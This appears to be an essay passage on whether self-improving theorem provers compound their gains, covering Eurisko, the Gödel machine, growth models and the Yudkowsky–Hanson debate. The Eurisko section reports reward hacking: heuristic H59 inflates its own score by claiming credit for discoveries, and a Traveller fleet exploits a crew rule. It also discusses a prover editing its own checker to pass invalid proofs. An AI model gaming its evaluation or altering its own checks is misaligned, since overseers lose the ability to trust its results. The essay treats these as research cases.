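Known concepts and a great deal of search were enough, or nearly enough, to settle a conjecture that had been open for 167 years. Claude could have recalled many of the ingredients of the proof, though not the proof itself, since none existed. Theta lifts certainly came from human work. To rule out a human source for the long chains, we would have to search Claude's training text for a similar idea that someone may have expressed in quite different words.

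The same doubt applies to any concept such a model seems to invent, but not to the stack agent's lemmas, because that agent had no text to recall. This is the main reason to study provers that start from axioms.

One could reply that starting from nothing is an unnecessary handicap. Human mathematicians learn the existing concepts and occasionally add a new one, usually because a problem requires it. Bessis quotes the Fields Medalist Peter Scholze as saying that nobody can find the right definitions by pure thought and that one has to find the problems that require them. A prover that starts from axioms has none of the many such problems people have collected. It would probably never reach the Riemann hypothesis if it had to rediscover modern number theory first. On this view, we should give a model everything people know and see whether it adds concepts that mathematicians adopt.

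This view is clearly right if the aim is to prove theorems. The stack agent proved nine textbook exercises in propositional logic, and nothing suggests that its successors will soon compete with Claude. The view is less convincing if the aim is to find out whether a program can invent concepts, because mathematicians may take years to adopt a new concept, and even then it might have come from the model's training text.

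A possible compromise is to train a language model only on text written before a particular concept existed, then see whether it invents the concept. But older text is limited, and later ideas can enter the training data through modern editions and misdated documents.

The case for starting from axioms also has a weakness, because a method that works in a tiny formal system may fail in a large one. Researchers could test this by applying the stack agent's rule, which keeps the theorems a policy has most trouble proving again, to the lemmas in the original Riemann proof. They could then check whether the selected lemmas help prove new theorems more than the same number chosen at random.

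## What this shows about recursive self-improvement

A good rule for choosing lemmas would be worth much more if the lemmas a prover stored helped it find better ones later. This would be a small example of recursive self-improvement, in which a system's improvements make it better at finding further improvements. People usually discuss recursive self-improvement in the context of AI systems that design their own successors. A prover that grows its own library is far simpler, and researchers can inspect every part of it.

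The argument that its gains could compound goes like this:

1. Good lemmas and definitions shorten proofs, so the same amount of search reaches more theorems.
2. Some of the statements and concepts that come within reach make better lemmas and definitions than the existing ones.
3. Adding these to the library shortens proofs again, and the cycle repeats.

There is good evidence that stored lemmas help a search reach more theorems, since the stack agent of Ota and colleagues could have reached very few of its theorems without them. There is also some evidence that a better library leads to better lemmas. DreamProver solved more inequality problems after refining its library over several cycles than after a single pass, though its language model had already learned many of the lemmas. Neither result shows that improvement speeds up, since each round could help less than the one before.

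### A simple growth model

Whether gains speed up or slow down depends on how much a prover's current ability helps it improve. A simple model of this is

dx/dt = c · x^r

where x is the prover's ability, t is time, c is a positive constant, and r says how strongly present ability affects the speed of progress. If ability doubles, progress becomes 2^r times as fast, and the next doubling takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the last one. The table shows what happens when x starts at 1 and c is 1.

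| r | Ability after time t | First doubling takes | Second doubling takes | Third doubling takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 + t | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| ½ | (1 + t/2)² | 0.83 | 1.17 | 1.66 |
| 1 | e^t | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

When r is below 1, ability grows without limit, but each doubling takes longer than the last. When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity after a finite time. No real system can do that, so the model must fail before then, for instance when the prover runs out of memory.

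*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) gives an example that behaves like the last row. Suppose engineers double the speed of computers every 18 months. If the engineers were themselves programs running on those computers, the first doubling would take 18 months, the next nine, the one after that four and a half, and the infinite series would be over in 36 months. Yudkowsky thinks the example hints that research would go much faster if researchers could speed up their own thinking, but doesn't offer it as a forecast.

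In the opposite case that Yudkowsky describes, w units of work improve the system by only log w. If w is 1,000, the improvement is about 6.908. Adding this to the original work and trying again gives log 1,006.908, or about 6.915, so reinvesting the gain adds only 0.1%. A prover without a library has much the same problem, because even a huge increase in computing extends its search by only a few steps. With a library, the prover can get further in the same number of steps by starting each search from more advanced lemmas.

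However, r depends on how we measure ability. A prover that builds the worthless chain T₀, "T₀ and T₀", and so on doubles the unwrapped length of its theorems at a steady rate. Its r is 1 if we measure ability by unwrapped length, but 0 if we use the logarithm of that length. An estimate of r therefore means very little unless the scale measures something we care about.

### What an estimate of r would take

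One reasonable scale for a prover's ability is how much computing its library saves on problems that the prover didn't choose. Suppose a prover needed 1,000 hours of computing to solve half of a fixed set of problems with its first library, and needs 100 with its current one. On this scale, its ability has risen from 1 to 10. Some problems will be out of reach with the early libraries, so researchers would need several sets of increasing difficulty, each of which two successive generations can attempt.

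They would also need to measure how quickly ability rises for a given amount of computing. If it rises by 3 per 1,000 hours when it is at 10, and by 5 per 1,000 hours when it is at 20, then

r = log(5/3) / log 2 ≈ 0.74

Two measurements like this aren't enough, because small errors matter a lot. After one doubling of ability, progress would be 1.7 times as fast if r were 0.8 and 2.3 times as fast if it were 1.2, a difference that could easily be noise. After three doublings the figures would be 5.3 and 12.1, which are much easier to tell apart.

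Finally, the experiment has to isolate the library's effect, because the policy improves too. Researchers could give an early library to one untrained prover and a late library to another, with the same computing budget, and see which prover adds more useful lemmas. This would test directly whether a better library helps a prover improve the library further. They would have to fix every setting in advance, since otherwise the growth might come from people adjusting the system between rounds.

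No existing experiment comes close to this. Minimo ran for five iterations, and its gains shrank in the last ones. The average length of the proofs it found for its own conjectures less than doubled in each of the three areas of mathematics. In arithmetic, it rose from 2.36 steps to 3.35. Minimo's library never changed, so we can't tell from its results whether a growing library would have kept the gains from shrinking.

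The stack agent isolates the library's effect better, because each generation starts with a new policy and inherits only the lemmas. But Ota and colleagues set the number of new lemmas by hand, so any growth curve would largely reflect those choices. EvoAbstract's search for better interestingness measures levelled off in two of its three settings.

Poesia and colleagues hope that a growing library and a way of searching it might turn Minimo into a self-improving agent limited only by its computing power. They may be right, but that wouldn't settle how fast such an agent would improve. An agent that gained the same small amount from every extra hour of computing would also fit that description, with an r of 0.

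### Which parts of a prover can change

How far a prover can improve itself also depends on which of its parts it can change. There are six main candidates:

- the weights, which are the numbers in its neural network that training adjusts
- the library
- the search procedure, such as the rule for choosing which position to explore next
- the criterion of usefulness, which decides what the prover keeps
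- the proof checker
- the axioms

The table shows which of these some of the systems can change. It includes Eurisko, the program that Douglas Lenat built after AM.

| System | Weights | Library | Search procedure | Criterion of usefulness | Checker | Axioms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimo | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Stack agent | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| DreamProver | No | Yes | No | No | No | No |
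| FERMAT with EvoAbstract | Has none | Yes, within an episode | No | Yes | No | No |
| Eurisko | Has none | Yes | Partly | Partly | Has none | Has none |

Even when the criterion changes, the standard used to evaluate it stays the same. EvoAbstract rewrites its interestingness measures but evaluates them all against the same list of human concepts.

If the checker and axioms stay fixed, a bad change elsewhere can at worst waste time or fill the library with useless theorems. A prover that could edit its own checker might appear to improve by accepting invalid proofs, which would make every later result suspect. Eurisko had a problem of this kind.

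### Eurisko

AM stalled because it could invent concepts but not good heuristics for working with them. Lenat (1983) tried to fix this with EURISKO, which stored heuristics in the same format as mathematical concepts so that heuristics could also modify other heuristics.

In one case, a heuristic called H12 had often succeeded, so Eurisko applied another heuristic to make it more general, replacing an "and" with an "or" in the quick test for whether H12 might be relevant. The new version passed this test much more often but was useful no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One that it kept permanently was never to replace "and" with "or" in the conditions of a heuristic.

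At first, changes to heuristics almost always made them worse, because each heuristic consisted of large blocks of code. Over six years, Lenat and later Eurisko itself broke these blocks into more specific types of entry, or slots, and the average entry shrank from 60 lines to three. Small changes then produced useful heuristics much more often. Eurisko also added about one new type of slot for every seven new heuristics it found. This is the best historical support for the idea that a better vocabulary makes further improvements easier to find, although Lenat designed much of the vocabulary himself.

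Eurisko's best-known success was in a tournament for Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. It started with a fleet of 20 large ships, similar to most human players' fleets. After many simulated battles, it settled on 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons, and won the national tournament in 1981. It won again with a different fleet in 1982, after the organizers changed the rules. But Lenat went through its output about every 12 hours of running time, removing bad heuristics and rewarding good ones. He gives Eurisko only about 40% of the credit for the win.

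Eurisko did less well in mathematics. In about 500 hours, it considered a thousand new concepts and kept 200, including 11 valuable heuristics and seven useful types of slot. It found no powerful new heuristics specific to set theory or number theory, and Lenat suggests this is because people had already explored these fields too thoroughly. He also calls propositional logic a poor field for automated discovery because few heuristics apply there. He considers it even worse for discovering new heuristics because people already know those few well. If he is right, the stack agent's small formal system is a poor test of whether a prover can learn better ways to search.

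Eurisko's changes to its own program were also less successful than its changes to heuristics. Modifying the code that controlled its search always caused bugs. It occasionally made its other code faster by substituting a quicker test for equality, but most of these substitutions introduced errors.

Another problem came from how Eurisko judged usefulness. A new heuristic, H59, soon had nearly the highest possible score, and Lenat couldn't at first see why. Whenever Eurisko made a valuable conjecture, H59 was adding its own name to the list of discoverers. Heuristics had access to all of Eurisko's code and could have got around any ordinary safeguard, so Lenat moved a small part of the program into a protected core that they couldn't modify.

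Eurisko shows that a program can improve some of its own search rules. It is much weaker evidence that such improvements compound, because Lenat didn't measure whether later heuristics were easier to find than earlier ones, and his regular pruning would have made the answer hard to interpret. Other researchers couldn't examine the program, because the code became available only after Lenat's death in 2023, according to a wiki article by Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox.

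### The Gödel machine

Eurisko tested its changes after making them, whereas the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, would need a proof before making any. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a program that searches for proofs, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its goal, and what is known about its environment. It may rewrite any part of its software, including the proof search, but only after proving that making the change now will serve its goal better than keeping the current code and continuing to search, which might lead to an even better rewrite.

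This would prevent tricks like H59's, as long as the axioms describe the goal correctly. But it also rules out helpful changes whose benefit the machine can't prove. Storing A → A is a simple example. Doing so speeds up the stack agent's blind search only if enough future proofs use it, and the agent can't prove from logic alone which problems it will face. A Gödel machine would need axioms about its future problems, and if those were wrong, a valid proof could still lead it to make a bad change.

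Requiring proofs also takes time. Yudkowsky expects a project whose AI must prove its own modifications correct to fall behind less careful competitors. Existing provers must prove every theorem, but they choose what to keep by rules of thumb and experience, which makes them closer to Eurisko than to such an AI.

### What incompleteness does and doesn't limit

New definitions don't let a prover prove any more statements in its original language, and lemmas already follow from its axioms, so both only make proofs easier to find. To prove statements that don't follow from its current axioms, a prover needs new ones. Goodstein's theorem, for example, is a statement about whole numbers that follows from the standard axioms of set theory but not from the usual axioms of arithmetic.

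New axioms would not help the stack agent, because its system already proves every valid propositional formula, and adding any other formula would make the system inconsistent. For example, if the agent added A → B as an axiom, it could substitute a theorem for A and ⊥ for B, then derive ⊥, a contradiction, by modus ponens.

In richer systems, new axioms can be useful, but a prover can't show that they are safe using only its current system. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent formal system can't prove its own consistency if it includes basic arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Suppose a prover works in such a system, S, and is considering a new axiom, A. If it could prove in S that S and A together are consistent, it would also have proved S consistent, because any contradiction in S would remain after adding A. The theorem rules this out. A stronger system might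 be able to prove that S and A together are consistent, but then the prover would have to rely on the stronger system.

This limits certainty but hardly limits practical gains. People face the same limit, and they do mathematics with axioms whose consistency they accept without proof. Lean's three standard axioms are enough for a great deal of mathematics. When provers fail today, it is almost always because the search takes too much computation, and the amount needed can fall enormously without any change to the axioms.

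Yudkowsky discusses a similar argument based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces something. If self-improvement means an increase in the Kolmogorov complexity of an isolated, deterministic system, it provably grows no faster than the logarithm of time. But nothing shows that a system needs this kind of increase to do useful things. For example, a library grown from axioms can be reproduced from a short description of the axioms, the search program and the running time, yet having it can still turn a hopeless search into an easy one.

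### The debate between Yudkowsky and Hanson

If logic doesn't settle how far self-improvement can go, the answer depends on how large the returns are. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at all such activities "could design even better machines". Good thought this would unquestionably lead to an "intelligence explosion".

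Yudkowsky treats the outcome of recursive self-improvement as an open question and compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction. In a chain reaction, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron leads to. If every improvement leads to further improvements half its size, k is 0.5, and the whole chain adds up to only twice the original improvement. If k is above 1, the chain keeps growing, at a speed that also depends on how long each step takes. In the first artificial chain reaction, in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes, because growth depended on a few neutrons that arrived late. With the same k and no such delay, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second. Training a new policy after each expansion of the library delays a prover in a similar way.

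Yudkowsky expects large returns from self-improvement. He argues that the evolution of human intelligence doesn't seem to have needed exponentially more time for each advance. People have also made all their discoveries without being able to redesign their brains, whereas an AI could use its discoveries to improve its own software. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical that one system could get far ahead of the rest. He and Yudkowsky began a debate in late 2008 and later published it as a book. Much of their disagreement was about whether the gains would stay within one system.

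Hanson's main objection is that a single project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, while everyone else was trying to do the same. He sees intelligence as skill at many tasks that depend on many separate parts, with no single place to improve it. Yudkowsky agrees that poorer economies can catch up because knowledge spreads between countries, but points out that improvements in human ancestors' brains never spread to chimpanzees. On this view, it matters a great deal whether AI systems can use each other's improvements.

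Provers provide some evidence on this point, and it favours Hanson. A lemma is easy to share because anyone can check its proof, and the stack agent's lemmas helped GPT-5 even though the two systems have little else in common. A policy is much harder to transfer because it depends on a particular network and set of actions. The evidence is more mixed on whether one key idea can make a big difference. Mathlib's usefulness comes from hundreds of thousands of entries, but two definitions were enough to turn failure into success on Boolos's problem about f(5, 5).

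They also drew different lessons from Eurisko. Yudkowsky thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built, but he thought it lacked insight, the abstract understanding that lets people skip most of a search. Hanson preferred Lenat's own conclusion. As *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts, Lenat decided that AI systems learn slowly because they know so little, and went on to build Cyc, a hand-written database that now has about 25 million axioms.

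The gap between Claude and the stack agent shows that Lenat and Hanson were right that knowledge matters. But today's strongest provers got their knowledge mainly from training on text, so people didn't have to write it out by hand. Their success doesn't settle whether a system that starts with very little knowledge can make up for that by improving itself.

### When there is no exact checker

A natural objection to drawing wider lessons from provers is that mathematics has an exact checker and most fields don't. A prover can try millions of bad ideas because the checker rejects every invalid proof. No comparable check exists for whether a business strategy or a political argument is sound.

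Fields other than mathematics also have quick, automatic tests. A computer can run a program on test cases, time it, and sometimes prove it correct. Much of AI research is also testable, since researchers can measure whether a change to a training method lowers a model's error on new data. But these tests are easier to exploit than a proof checker. In the game Traveller, a hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100, which was still enough. This was a legal way to win the game, but it was useless for designing real ships.

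Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously but don't assume that it will end in superintelligence, and they expect the pace of AI's effects to depend more on people and organizations than on capability. If they are right about the gap, self-improvement could be fast in the parts of research where answers can be verified and slow in open-ended parts, such as deciding which questions to study.

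The same gap exists within mathematics. A checker can't determine whether a lemma is worth keeping, whether a definition is good, or which conjecture to try next. These choices have been the hardest part for provers that start from axioms. Such provers are therefore more relevant to other fields than the objection suggests, because they also have to make open-ended judgements, though they can test them later on new proofs.

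### Automation of AI research in 2026

AI systems already contribute to AI research by writing code, running experiments and helping to train new models, though not by growing a library from axioms. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

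This is a very rapid change, but the share of work doesn't directly measure how much faster research goes. Suppose the 26% stands for work that would otherwise have taken 26% of researchers' time, and that Claude did it instantly. The other 74% would take as long as before, so research would go at most about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The effect could be larger if Claude also helps with work it doesn't lead, or smaller if supervising it takes a lot of time.

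METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures ability more directly. Its *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) tracks the length of tasks that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long they take a skilled human. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026 it had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and METR estimated that it was doubling about every 3.6 months.

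If AI's own contributions were the only cause of this progress, a constant doubling time would mean that r is 1. But the computing power available for AI also grew rapidly over the same period, and steady exponential growth in outside resources could produce the same curve even if AI contributed nothing. To estimate r, researchers would have to separate the effects of these causes, just as they would have to separate the effects of a prover's library, policy and computing budget.

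In recursive self-improvement, the closest thing to a prover's library is probably the software that AI agents write for later agents to use. Researchers could run the same model on the same research tasks with the same computing budget, once with last year's tools and once with this year's, and compare its progress.
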